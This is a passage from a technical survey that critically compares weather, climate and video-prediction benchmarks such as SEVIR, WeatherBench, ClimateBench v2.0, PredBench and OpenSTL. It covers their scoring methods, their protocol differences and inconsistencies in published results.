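Models now differ most in how well they predict intense storms. *ForeSay* (Ling, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) compared models on SEVIR with frames reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. At the highest threshold, the diffusion model DiffCast had a CSI of 0.075 and the deterministic model AlphaPre had 0.054. The two scored almost the same on two other radar datasets, MeteoNet and Shanghai, so diffusion alone does not guarantee better forecasts of heavy rain.

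Ling and colleagues' own model, ForeSay, scored 0.146, 22% above the best competitor. A vision-language model first writes a description of how the storm will develop, and a generator related to diffusion models produces eight forecasts from it. ForeSay combines them by starting from one forecast and adding or removing heavy rain at each pixel according to how many of the eight contain it, because averaging them would blur the storm cores. Its score is therefore for a combined forecast tuned for heavy rain, and is not a fair measure of one sample.

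Large relative gains at the highest threshold barely change the mean CSI. Doubling CSI there from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the six-threshold average by less than 0.01. *PrecipJEPA* (2026) reports a 118.6% improvement over the strongest baseline at SEVIR's highest threshold, but only a 7.1% improvement over AlphaPre in overall CSI. Its model forecasts three hours ahead. By the last frame its CSI on SEVIR has fallen to 0.149, which is still the highest among the models compared.

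Papers also use SEVIR in different ways, which greatly affects the scores. The table shows results for the same model, Earthformer, in five papers.

| Source | Mean CSI | CSI at the highest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PredBench | 0.439 | 0.164 |
| *Extreme Weather Nowcasting via Local Precipitation Pattern Prediction* | 0.431 | 0.145 |
| *Learning to Refine* (2026) | 0.323 | 0.053 |
| *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) | 0.289 | 0.025 |
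| *StormDiT* (2026) | 0.289 | 0.025 |

The first two results are for one-hour forecasts. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* follows a different protocol, taken from the AlphaPre paper. *StormDiT* describes its test as a one-hour benchmark, but its Earthformer scores are identical to those under the AlphaPre protocol. It reports a CSI of 0.130 at the highest threshold for its own diffusion transformer and presents this as a transformative gain over the models in its table. That score is lower than Earthformer's in either of the other one-hour tests. If the baseline scores come from a harder test than the one used for StormDiT, much of its apparent lead could be due to the difference in protocol.

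## What do the global weather and climate datasets test?

Global weather datasets test how well a model predicts the state of the atmosphere from six hours to about two weeks ahead. Radar maps cover one region and support forecasts for an hour or two. A forecast for next week needs data from the whole globe, because the weather that will reach Europe in several days may be over the Pacific today. Climate benchmarks deal with averages over decades, which can't be tested by comparing predicted frames with real ones.

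### How the atmosphere becomes a frame

Researchers divide the globe into a grid of latitude and longitude cells. Each cell is a pixel, and each physical quantity at each height is a channel. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) provides three grids. The coarsest has 32 rows and 64 columns, with cells about 600 km wide at the equator, and the finest has 128 rows and 256 columns.

Meteorologists usually give heights as air pressures, which fall from about 1,000 hectopascals (hPa) at sea level to 500 hPa at about 5.5 km. The most common test variable is the geopotential at 500 hPa, or Z500, which is the height where the pressure is 500 hPa multiplied by the strength of gravity. Dividing Z500 by 9.81 gives that height in metres. Large areas of high and low pressure appear as bumps and dips in the 500 hPa surface. Pangu-Weather, a neural network for global forecasting, predicts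 five quantities at each of 13 pressure levels and four more near the ground, for 69 channels in total. PredBench also has 69 channels, probably the same ones.

A global frame has no left or right edge, so a storm can't enter from outside as it can on a radar map. But the same pattern behaves differently in different rows of the frame, because the Earth's rotation deflects winds by an amount that depends on latitude. Forty years of hourly maps make about 350,000 frames, but Rasp and colleagues estimate that only about 15,000 of them are distinct if a new weather situation arises once a day.

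### Reanalysis

Nobody measures the weather in every cell. The frames come from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which works through the past in 12-hour windows:

1. A physical model, which solves equations for the motion and heat of the air, makes a short forecast from the previous window's result.
2. Software compares this forecast with the observations made during the window.
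3. It adjusts the state of the atmosphere to fit both, giving more weight to whichever it expects to be more accurate.
4. The forecast for the next window starts from the adjusted state.

ERA5 drew on about 0.75 million observations a day in 1979 and 24 million in 2019 (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026, *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*). Where observations are sparse, the "correct" frame is largely a model's estimate. ERA5 represents pressure patterns and high-level winds well, but its rainfall often differs greatly from rain gauge measurements. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) call the rain scores in *WeatherBench 2* a placeholder until they have better data.

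### Latitude weighting and anomaly correlation

Every row of the grid has the same number of cells, but the circles of latitude shrink towards the poles. A cell's width is proportional to the cosine of its latitude φ. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so a cell there covers half the area of one at the equator and should count half as much. With J rows, the weight of row j is:

wⱼ = cos φⱼ / [(1/J) Σ cos φ]

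For a forecast f and true values o in N cells, the latitude-weighted root mean squared error is:

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ wⱼ(f − o)²]

Without the weights, the rows beyond 60 degrees north and south would make up a third of the average, although they cover only 13% of the Earth's surface.

The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures whether a forecast has the right departures from normal. A tester subtracts the climatology c, which is the long-term average for that place and time of year, from both the forecast and the truth. With f′ = f − c and o′ = o − c:

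ACC = Σ wⱼf′o′ / √(Σ wⱼf′² × Σ wⱼo′²)

Without subtracting the climatological average, a model would score well just by predicting that the poles are colder than the tropics. A perfect forecast has an anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) of 1. ECMWF considers the predicted positions of large weather systems to have no value once ACC drops below 0.6. ACC doesn't measure the overall size of the anomalies, so an otherwise perfect forecast that halved every departure from normal would still score 1.

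### One name, several tests

At least five different tests use WeatherBench's name or data.

| Test | Variables | Prediction | Main scores | Includes physical forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherBench (2020) | Mainly Z500 and temperature at 850 hPa | 3 and 5 days ahead | Weighted RMSE | Yes |
| OpenSTL, single variable | 1 | 12 hourly frames from 12 | Squared and absolute error | No |
| OpenSTL, several variables | 4 | 4 six-hourly frames from 4 | Squared and absolute error | No |
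| PredBench | 69 | 1 six-hourly frame from 2, then a rollout to 5 days | Weighted RMSE, ACC | No |
| WeatherBench 2 (2023) | 8 headline variables | Up to 14 days ahead | Weighted RMSE, ACC and probabilistic scores | Yes |

*WeatherBench Probability* (2022) adds probabilistic scores to the original data. WeatherBench-X is evaluation software that *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) describes as a modular way to compute forecast scores, so a result from it means little unless the dataset is also named.

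The tests also serve different purposes. OpenSTL gives every network the same data, so differences in score come mostly from the networks' design and training. WeatherBench 2 fixes only what a model must predict. Developers choose the inputs, grid and training data, so the benchmark compares whole forecasting systems, both with each other and with ECMWF's operational forecasts. A high rank in OpenSTL or PredBench does not show that a model would be useful to a forecaster.

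### Why a six-hour correlation of 0.998 says little

In PredBench, ten of the twelve models have an ACC between 0.9974 and 0.9989 for Z500 six hours ahead. These scores are nearly equal, but the worst of the ten, MAU, has a 53% larger error than the best, Earthformer (120.2 against 78.7 m²/s², or about 12 metres against 8).

The two results are consistent. If the predicted anomalies are as large overall as the real ones, with a typical size σ, then:

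RMSE² ≈ 2σ²(1 − ACC)

The useful information is in the gap between ACC and 1, which is 0.0026 for MAU and 0.0011 for Earthformer. MAU's squared error is about 2.4 times Earthformer's, as expected from the ratio of these gaps.

The formula also suggests that PredBench's correlations are too high. Its Z500 scores imply a σ of about 1,670 m²/s², but in the 2020 WeatherBench paper, Rasp and colleagues found that real weather differed from the average for the calendar week by only 816 m²/s², and from a single average over all years and seasons by 1,075. Wang and colleagues may therefore have subtracted a cruder average, which would raise models' scores for predicting predictable differences between places or seasons. With a σ of 816, Earthformer's ACC would be about 0.995 and MAU's about 0.989.

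Even these lower values would be high, because large pressure patterns change so little in six hours that repeating the last frame would also score well. Physical forecasts are a harder standard. Earthformer has PredBench's lowest error for air temperature two metres above the ground, at 1.59 K after six hours, whereas ECMWF's operational forecast in the 2020 paper had an error of 1.35 K after three days. The comparison is rough because the grids differ, but none of PredBench's networks looks close to a competitive weather model.

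A model that predicts well six hours ahead may still predict poorly five days ahead. In 2020, Rasp and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to predict six hours ahead, then repeatedly fed its predictions back in to forecast further. The forecasts were good for about a day and a half, but then the errors grew rapidly, and by day five they were about twice those of a network trained to predict five days ahead directly. Six-hour forecasts have almost no practical use anyway, since global forecasting systems take about seven hours to gather data and publish a result.

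PhyDNet and MCVD, the other two models in PredBench, have Z500 errors of 1,698 and 1,555 in six-hour forecasts, higher than the error of about 1,075 from predicting the all-year average every day. As with MCVD's result on storm radar, errors this large suggest a fault in training or data handling and should not count against either type of model.

### How learned models overtook physical ones

In 2020, neural networks were far behind. The table converts the Z500 errors in the original WeatherBench paper to metres.

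| Forecast | Error after 3 days (metres) | Error after 5 days (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Last frame repeated | 95 | 105 |
| Average for the calendar week | 83 | 83 |
| Convolutional network, direct | 64 | 77 |
| Physical model on a coarse grid (about 210 km) | 27 | 47 |
| ECMWF's operational forecast | 16 | 34 |

At three days, the network's error was four times that of the operational forecast. At five days, the network was only slightly more accurate than predicting the average for the time of year. It was a simple baseline given only two variables, but other early networks did not match the physical models either.

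Neural networks for weather forecasting introduced in 2022 and 2023 used many more variables and much finer grids than earlier ones. WeatherBench 2 compares several of them with ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, HRES, and its ensemble, ENS, which runs 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. For 2020, Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast had lower errors than HRES on most of the main variables. The best learned models also beat the ensemble average for the first three to six days. GraphCast takes about a minute on one chip to make a forecast, while a 15-day run of ECMWF's physical model takes about 50 minutes on more than 8,000 processor cores.

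By 2026, learned models also led in probabilistic forecasting. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) present a Google model that makes 64 forecasts at a time, each 15 days long. They scored it with CRPS, which compares a whole set of forecasts with what happened. On the weather of 2024, it improved on WeatherNext 2 by roughly 5% for conditions well above the ground, and its lead over ENS was larger. The 5% improvement is equivalent to predicting about six hours further ahead with the same accuracy. That gain came little more than a year after WeatherNext 2, whereas it would have taken two and a half years at the earlier average pace of about one day per decade.

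ECMWF now runs a learned ensemble, AIFS ENS. In a live comparison from 1 July to 11 August 2026, WeatherNext 3 beat the second version of AIFS ENS by an average of about 10% on upper-level variables over the first week of the forecast. Six summer weeks are a small sample, and Google's team ran the test, but WeatherNext 3 led on all of those variables.

Learned weather models still rely on physical ones. WeatherNext 3 takes in satellite images directly, but its other main input is ECMWF's analysis, an estimate of current conditions that depends on a physical model. Its training data include ERA5, which also depends on a physical model.

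### Which frames count as the truth?

WeatherBench 2 scores most learned models against ERA5 but scores HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, so each forecast is compared with the data it started from. If HRES were scored against ERA5 instead, it would already have an error at the start of the forecast.

Starting from ERA5 gives learned models some information about the future. For a forecast starting at midnight, ERA5 uses observations up to nine hours later, while the operational analysis uses only the next three hours. The WeatherBench 2 paper cites a difference of up to 5% in GraphCast's error between start times with longer and shorter look-aheads. But the paper also includes versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from the operational analysis, and their scores are very similar to those of the versions that start from ERA5.

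Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, tested how much the choice of dataset used as the truth matters. For sea-level pressure and wind speed, GraphCast generally came first, Pangu-Weather second and HRES third, whichever dataset was used. For temperature near the ground, HRES's rank depended on the dataset. When all three models started from the operational analysis and were scored against it, GraphCast was best for every variable and lead time, and HRES beat Pangu-Weather on temperature.

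ERA5 can also be wrong. Christensen and colleagues studied the errors in GraphCast's six-hour forecasts and found that its temperatures over the Ethiopian Highlands were sometimes about 5 K colder than ERA5's, on around 7% of mornings from 2014 to 2016. The cause was abrupt jumps in ERA5. Some weather stations in the area had reported at a different time of day from the one ERA5 assumed. Quality checks usually rejected their readings, but those that passed warmed an area about 1,000 km across in ERA5. GraphCast had trained on ERA5 but had largely learned to ignore the fault, so the benchmark counted its correct forecasts on those mornings as errors.

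Scoring forecasts against measurements avoids this circularity. *WeatherReal* (2024) uses weather station measurements, and the WeatherNext 3 team used stations that they had kept out of training. For temperature in the first days of the forecast, WeatherNext 3's CRPS was up to 40% better than that of ENS. But WeatherNext 3 had trained on other stations, and weather services normally correct a physical model's output statistically before publishing it. According to the WeatherBench 2 paper, such corrections can improve CRPS by up to 20%, so they might close part of the gap. Stations are also scarce in many regions, and one in a valley may not represent the whole grid cell around it.

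The size of an improvement can depend heavily on the measurements used to score the forecast. WeatherNext 3's main rain forecast improved on earlier global models by up to 60% when scored against a satellite-based estimate called IMERG, 30% against US radar and 10% against rain gauges. The gauge comparison used daily totals instead of six-hour ones, which may explain some of the difference. IMERG was one of the model's training targets, so the radar and gauge results are better evidence of improvement.

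### Smooth forecasts

When the outcome is uncertain, a network trained to minimise squared error blurs a storm just as it blurs a robot arm. WeatherBench 2 shows learned models losing fine detail this way over the first three days of a forecast. For Hurricane Laura in 2020, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather predicted the track well but made the storm too weak, while HRES predicted both the track and the intensity well.

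The choice of score can reverse the ranking of forecasts. WeatherBench 2 scores daily rain with SEEPS, which classes each place as dry, light rain or heavy rain and discourages smooth forecasts. HRES ranks first on SEEPS and the smoothest forecasts, such as the ensemble average, do worse, while the order is the opposite on RMSE.

Physical models do not train on any score, so RMSE may favour networks that do. Gneiting and colleagues propose a way round this, the potential CRPS:

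1. For each model and place, collect the single-valued forecasts and the outcomes.
2. Turn each forecast into a set of probabilities by the same statistical method, which finds the best CRPS possible as long as a higher forecast never leads to a lower predicted range.
3. Average the resulting CRPS.

GraphCast still beats HRES on the potential CRPS, so its lead does not come only from training on the score that the benchmark uses. However, the potential CRPS measures how much information a forecast contains after correction, so it would not penalize a model that was always 5 K too warm. It also treats each place separately and doesn't test whether the whole map looks like real weather.

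### Extremes and regional gaps

Heatwaves and violent storms are too rare to affect a globally averaged score much. Scoring only the days with extreme events gives them more weight but rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who predicted a heatwave every day would look perfect on a test made up of heatwaves.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, keep all the days but score only the probabilities for extreme values. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y will be at most z, the score for values above a threshold t is:

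twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

The term 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise. A false alarm on an ordinary day now worsens the score. Biegert and colleagues applied Gneiting and colleagues' statistical correction and found that GraphCast and another network, FuXi, were more informative than HRES in most settings, even at thresholds for record-breaking weather.

This is compatible with the result for Hurricane Laura. If GraphCast consistently makes strong winds too weak, the correction can restore them, but someone who reads the raw map will still underestimate the danger. The evidence also covers less than one year of weather and uses ERA5 as the main ground truth. The WeatherNext 3 evaluation of rain stops at 4 mm in six hours, which is far from extreme, because heavier rain was too rare to score reliably. *ExtremePhysBench* lists more specialised tests, including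 ExtremeWeatherBench, which compares forecasts of selected hazards with observations, and TCBench, which covers the tracks and strength of tropical cyclones.

A global average can also hide poor forecasts for particular places. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) breaks down the errors of six learned models by country, region, national income, and land or water. Every model's accuracy was uneven in all four breakdowns. The paper defines a perfectly fair model as one with the same RMSE everywhere, but this standard is questionable because weather is much more changeable in some places than in others. Temperatures vary little from day to day in the tropics, so even a poor forecast there can have a small error.

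Comparing each place with its own climatology is fairer. On that basis, Gneiting and colleagues found GraphCast less skilful in the tropics than at middle latitudes for the first few days, though the pattern seemed to reverse later. GraphCast's accuracy relative to physical models also varies by place and season. In *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil*, Rowell and Kupssinskü (2026) found that in winter, when fast-moving weather systems cross southern Brazil, GraphCast predicted Z500 there less accurately than HRES from day two to day seven. It was again more accurate than HRES at longer range, where they think its smoothness helped.

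### Weather and climate are different tests

A weather forecast predicts conditions at a particular time. Small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is no more accurate than the seasonal average. The WeatherBench 2 paper cites estimates that this limit is about 15 days for middle latitudes. Current forecasts reach about 10 days.

A climate projection predicts statistics, such as the average summer temperature or the number of storms in a typical winter. A climate model that shows a storm over Paris on 3 March 2050 can still be good if that day turns out to be calm, but not if its winters have twice as many storms as real ones. RMSE on individual days would penalise the storm that didn't happen and could miss the excess of storms overall. Climate projections also have to cover conditions outside the historical record, such as higher greenhouse gas levels.

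### ICAR-ENSO

ICAR-ENSO falls between the two. It tests forecasts of El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world. The ocean changes much more slowly than the air, so forecasts of particular months can be useful well beyond the two-week limit for weather forecasts. Models receive 12 monthly maps showing how far sea surface temperatures depart from normal and predict the next 14.

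The main score is the correlation between predicted and real three-month moving averages of the Niño 3.4 index. The index is the average departure from normal sea surface temperature in a central part of the tropical Pacific. Fourteen months give twelve such moving averages. In PredBench, MAU scores highest at 0.758 and the diffusion model MCVD lowest at 0.611. Earthformer, the best model on WeatherBench, is second to last at 0.702.

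The index and the error over the whole map can rank models differently. MCVD and MAU share the lowest RMSE, at 0.4105, but are at opposite ends of the ranking on the index. A model can predict most of the ocean well but predict the small area that matters for El Niño poorly. The correlation also doesn't measure strength, so a model that predicted every El Niño at half its true strength could still score 1.

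The dataset has about 7,200 sequences. Even if a new one began every month, they would span 600 years, so most of them presumably come from climate simulations. A good score may then partly show that a network can predict simulated El Niños, which may not behave exactly like real ones.

### ClimateBench v2.0

Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *ClimateBench v2.0*, test long-term projections. They start from a specific question: for a given path of future emissions, how will regional temperature and rainfall in 2050 differ from the average for 1995 to 2014? Physical, learned and mixed models can all take part, and each has to supply several simulations. The tests have three tiers:

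- **Tier I** checks basic physical behaviour, such as whether the model conserves energy and responds sensibly to outside influences on the climate.
- **Tier II** compares the simulations with observations made after 2015, including temperature, rainfall and sea ice. The main score is a version of CRPS that corrects for the number of simulations.
- **Tier III** tests unfamiliar climates. Models have to reproduce conditions 127,000, 21,000 and 6,000 years ago. Learned models also train on the historical part of a physical model's simulation and then predict that simulation's future.

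The first ClimateBench, from 2022, set a simpler task. It tested emulators, which are fast imitations of a particular climate model, against simulations from that model that were not used in training. An emulator could score perfectly and still reproduce all of the model's errors in representing the real climate.

Unlike a frame prediction test, ClimateBench v2.0 can offer only indirect evidence of how well a model predicts 2050, because there are no observations of 2050 to compare with its output. Watson-Parris and colleagues say it still has to be tested whether models that pass the benchmark will predict 2050 well. The record since 2015 is short, and natural variations may have pushed it above or below the long-term trend, so they consider passing Tier II necessary but not sufficient for a model to be trustworthy. Tier III comes closest to checking predictions against a hidden answer,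 but that answer is a simulated future rather than the real one.

The inputs also differ, since a frame predictor continues from recent frames, while a climate model has to respond to changes in emissions. A learned model can match today's climate by memorising how past emissions and temperatures rose together, then fail when emissions follow a new path. WeatherNext 3 could not enter in its present form because it was trained on data from after 2015, which the rules reserve for testing, and because its inputs don't include greenhouse gas levels, so it cannot distinguish between emissions paths.

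## Does a good result on one dataset carry over to another?

A model's rank on one dataset is often a poor guide to its rank on another. PredBench is useful for checking this because Wang and colleagues trained the same twelve models on fourteen datasets under shared settings.

### Which models lead in each field

The table shows how four of the models rank among the twelve, where 1 is best. The ranks are based on PSNR for camera video and Moving MNIST, CSI for SEVIR, Z500 error for WeatherBench, and correlation with the El Niño index for ICAR-ENSO. The last column ranks MCVD by FVD instead.

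| Dataset | PredRNN++ | TAU | Earthformer | MCVD | MCVD by FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving MNIST | 1 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| KTH | 1 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Human3.6M | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| BAIR | 1 | 8 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| RoboNet | 4 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| BridgeData | 5 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| KITTI | 10 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| nuScenes | 3 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| SEVIR | 3 | 10 | 1 | 12 | – |
| WeatherBench | 2 | 5 | 1 | 11 | – |
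| ICAR-ENSO | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | – |

PredRNN++ leads on all three motion datasets and on BAIR. It ranks in the top five on every other dataset except KITTI, where its training may have gone badly. Wang and colleagues recommend it as a baseline, and the results in the table support that recommendation.

They also report that MCVD has the best LPIPS and FVD on every motion, robot and driving dataset except BridgeData. Their tables mostly match this claim, but two recurrent networks have a better LPIPS than MCVD on Moving MNIST.

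Earthformer's lead on the weather datasets is less secure than its ranks suggest. On SEVIR, it ranks first on CSI but only seventh on root mean squared error. On WeatherBench, its Z500 error is just 0.5% lower than PredRNN++'s, though its near-surface temperature error is 13% lower than that of TAU, the next best model. Wang and colleagues credit the transformer design, but Earthformer is the only transformer they tested, and it ranks second to last on ICAR-ENSO.

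### Do small datasets predict results on larger ones?

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's results on the motion datasets do not reliably indicate how it will perform on larger real-world datasets such as BridgeData, nuScenes, SEVIR and WeatherBench. The table gives rank correlations between pairs of datasets for the eleven deterministic models, calculated from their scores used earlier. A correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both datasets, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other.

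| | BridgeData | nuScenes | SEVIR | WeatherBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving MNIST | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| KTH | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Human3.6M | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

With only eleven models, a correlation below about 0.6 could easily be due to chance. Five of the twelve correlations are higher than that, including all three for nuScenes. Results on the small datasets therefore help predict results on the larger ones to some extent, but it is hard to know in advance which pairs will agree. Moving MNIST results predict storm radar results fairly well but robot video results hardly at all, while Human3.6M shows the opposite pattern.

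Dataset size is probably not the main reason. BridgeData and SEVIR are both large, yet their correlation is −0.32. The top three models on BridgeData (TAU, SimVPv2 and SimVP) are the bottom three of the eleven on SEVIR. Part of that reversal comes from ranking the models by a different score on each dataset, since by root mean squared error the same three models rank third, fourth and sixth on SEVIR.

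### Recurrent models and models that predict all frames at once

OpenSTL compares recurrent models with models such as SimVP and TAU, which produce all their frames at once. The table shows some of Tan and colleagues' results. Errors are squared and summed over each frame, and speeds are in frames per second on one V100 graphics processor.

| Model | Type | Moving MNIST error | Speed | KITTI-to-Caltech error | Speed |
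|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredRNN++ | Recurrent | 22.06 | 38 | 125.5 | 12 |
| PredRNN | Recurrent | 23.97 | 54 | 130.4 | 17 |
| ConvLSTM | Recurrent | 29.80 | 113 | 139.6 | 33 |
| DMVFN | Recurrent | 123.67 | 1,145 | 183.9 | 557 |
| TAU | All at once | 24.60 | 283 | 131.1 | 55 |
| SimVPv2 | All at once | 26.69 | 282 | 129.7 | 40 |
| SimVP | All at once | 32.15 | 209 | 160.2 | 57 |

On Moving MNIST, TAU is about seven times as fast as PredRNN++, with 12% more error. On the driving test it is more than four times as fast, with 4% more error and about a twentieth of the computation. For most uses that seems a good trade. DMVFN, which Tan and colleagues class as recurrent, is the fastest model in both tests, so their claim that recurrent models are always slower on Moving MNIST is too strong. DMVFN is very inaccurate on Moving MNIST, but it has the best LPIPS of all 23 models on the driving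 test.

All-at-once models generally do better than recurrent ones on OpenSTL's weather tests. For hourly forecasts of temperature near the ground, Tang and colleagues list squared errors of 1.162 for TAU and 1.238 for SimVP, which are all-at-once models, and 1.331 for PredRNN and 1.634 for PredRNN++, which are recurrent. PredRNN++, the best model on Moving MNIST, does worse here than ConvLSTM, at 1.521. However, the recurrent model MAU scores 1.251 and beats two of the all-at-once models.

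Tan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how fast the data change. Recurrent models follow changes from frame to frame, which should help when motion is fast. All-at-once models combine the whole sequence, which should suit slow changes such as traffic flow and weather. Tan and colleagues don't measure the speed of change in each dataset, so the explanation is hard to test with their results.

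PredBench supports parts of this account. PredRNN++ again leads on Moving MNIST and KTH, TAU is again about five times as fast, and the three best models for temperature near the ground are all-at-once ones. Other results don't fit:

- **Driving.** KITTI has large changes between frames, yet TAU has the best PSNR there.
- **Air pressure.** PredRNN++ and another recurrent model, E3D-LSTM, have lower Z500 errors than TAU and both versions of SimVP, although large pressure patterns change slowly.
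- **Traffic.** On TaxiBJ, the original PredRNN beats TAU in PredBench, while TAU beats PredRNN in OpenSTL. Both suites have models predict four frames from four.

The speed of change may still matter, but it does not explain these rankings by itself. A direct test would retrain both kinds of model on one dataset at several frame spacings, but Wang and colleagues changed the spacing only at test time. On BridgeData, TAU's lead over PredRNN++ shrank from 0.45 dB at the normal spacing to 0.19 dB at double and 0.04 dB at triple the spacing, as expected if the speed of change matters. On nuScenes, however, the gap hardly changed.

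### The same model and dataset, with very different scores

Scores for one model can differ greatly even when two papers list the same datasets. For TAU trained on KITTI and tested on Caltech, Tan and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.946 and a PSNR of 27.8 dB, while Wang and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.788 and a PSNR of 21.2 dB. The lower PSNR corresponds to more than four times the squared error.

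OpenSTL's and PredBench's scores can't be compared directly, mainly because OpenSTL's models predict one frame and PredBench's predict ten. The suites also use different numbers of training and test clips. If PredBench had reported a separate score for each predicted frame, readers could have compared the first frame's score with OpenSTL's result.

Newer papers add more versions of KITTI. *HMPDM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests its driving video model on nine-frame clips. *Flow and Depth Assisted Video Prediction with Latent Transformer* (2025) uses its own selection of city, residential and road scenes.

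| Source | Training clips | Test clips | Context frames and horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 3,160 | 3,095, all from Caltech | 10 to 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 9,209 | 2,198 from KITTI and 1,980 from Caltech | 10 to 10 |
| Li and colleagues | 759 | 150 | 4 to 5 |
| *Flow and Depth Assisted Video Prediction with Latent Transformer* | 2,497 | 639 | 10 frames in all |

Training settings can also differ between models on the same dataset. On BAIR, the original MCVD was trained to predict five frames from one or two context frames, while PredRNNv2 was trained to predict ten from two. PredBench's common setting makes the scores comparable, but it may suit some designs better than others. Wang and colleagues say that the effect of the number of context frames still needs study.

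Without a validation set, researchers may use the test clips to choose the best version of a model, which can inflate the reported scores. Setting aside training clips for validation can also change a close ranking. Wang and colleagues first trained models on Human3.6M without a validation set, and SimVPv2 scored slightly higher than PredRNN++ (34.08 against 34.06 dB). After they moved a tenth of the training clips into a validation set, PredRNN++ led by 34.11 to 34.01 dB, though both leads are too small to mean much.

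### Longer rollouts and an unfamiliar city

A model that is best at the usual horizon may not be best at a longer one. On BridgeData, Wang and colleagues found that TAU performed best over ten frames, but PredRNN++ did better when they extended the rollout to 30. On nuScenes, MCVD did well at both horizons.

On WeatherBench, Earthformer was best over the five-day rollout, and all-at-once models generally held up better than recurrent ones such as ConvLSTM and MAU. This is surprising because recurrent models normally forecast step by step. Wang and colleagues suggest that training to predict only one frame put the recurrent models at a disadvantage. A recurrent model trained this way is never trained to continue from its own output. On BridgeData, by contrast, it produces ten frames per training example. The explanation fits both datasets, but Wang and colleagues did not test it by training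 on longer weather sequences.

Testing models on a new place can change their ranking even more. For Traffic4Cast2021, Wang and colleagues trained the models on data from nine cities and tested them on Moscow.

| Model | Error in the nine training cities | Rank | Error in Moscow | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredRNN++ | 8.18 | 1 | 17.51 | 6 |
| TAU | 8.30 | 7 | 15.52 | 2 |
| Earthformer | 8.34 | 10 | 12.59 | 1 |

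In the familiar cities, the three models' root mean squared errors differ by less than 2%, but in Moscow PredRNN++'s error is 39% higher than Earthformer's. Moscow is the only new city in the test, with 2,576 sequences, so Earthformer's advantage might not hold elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also describe a significant lead for Earthformer on BridgeData's new scenes and tasks, but it has the best PSNR in only one of the three test groups there.

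### Changing the frame spacing

Wang and colleagues also tested models at two and three times the frame spacing used in training. On nuScenes, tripling the spacing raised TAU's FVD from 727 to 1,169 but MCVD's only from 107 to 140. They call MCVD the most robust model on the robot and driving data. The FVD results support this, but TAU's PSNR is still about 3 dB higher than MCVD's at triple spacing.

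Some decline is unavoidable in this test because ten frames at triple spacing span three times as much time, which is harder for any model to predict. Comparing each model with a copy trained at the wider spacing would show how much of the decline comes from the unfamiliar spacing.

The weather models were trained on maps six hours apart. Oddly, most of them predict temperature near the ground better when the test maps are 18 hours apart than when they are 12 hours apart.

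| Model | Temperature error (K) at 6, 12 and 18 hours | Z500 error (m²/s²) at 6, 12 and 18 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Earthformer | 1.59, 3.93, 3.27 | 79, 204, 356 |
| E3D-LSTM | 1.98, 3.74, 2.89 | 79, 209, 367 |
| TAU | 1.82, 3.80, 3.58 | 82, 213, 371 |
| SimVP | 1.92, 3.57, 3.61 | 93, 217, 370 |

Ten of the twelve models show this drop, with SimVP and MCVD the exceptions. The daily cycle of warming and cooling may explain it. In training, the map to be predicted comes 12 hours after the first context map, at the opposite time of day. The same is true at 18-hour spacing, where the gap is 36 hours. At 12-hour spacing the gap is 24 hours, so the two maps fall at the same time of day, and a model that had learned to expect night after day would make large errors.

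The results for the other variables fit this explanation. Z500 and the temperature about 1.5 km up depend less on the time of day, and forecasts of both get steadily worse with wider spacing in all twelve models. Wang and colleagues do not test the explanation, but separating the errors by local time would be a simple way to do so.

### Errors that readers can check

Some of the numbers printed in PredBench are wrong or inconsistent. It gives SimVPv2 and PredRNNv2 identical Cityscapes scores, so neither row should count in a comparison of recurrent and all-at-once models. There are at least three other cases. First, PredBench lists 175 million operations for PredRNN++ and 58.8 billion for the simpler ConvLSTM. OpenSTL gives 171.7 billion for PredRNN++, so the unit in PredBench is probably wrong by a factor of 1,000. This mistake seems to be why PredBench describes recurrent models such as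 PredRNN as slow despite needing little computation. Second, in a table that checks the software against the original code, Earthformer has a squared error of 73.92 and an absolute error of 23.93 on Moving MNIST. With pixels from 0 to 1, squaring an error cannot make it larger, so the two values must be swapped. MCVD's row has the same problem. Third, the main text gives the WeatherBench training years as 2010 to 2015, while the appendix gives 1979 to 2015. The appendix must be right, because 37 years at four maps a day make about 54,000 sequences, close to the 53,944 in the dataset table.

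The broad finding that rankings vary between datasets still holds despite these mistakes, but the mistakes are a good reason to check individual numbers before relying on a small difference.

### What large pretrained models change

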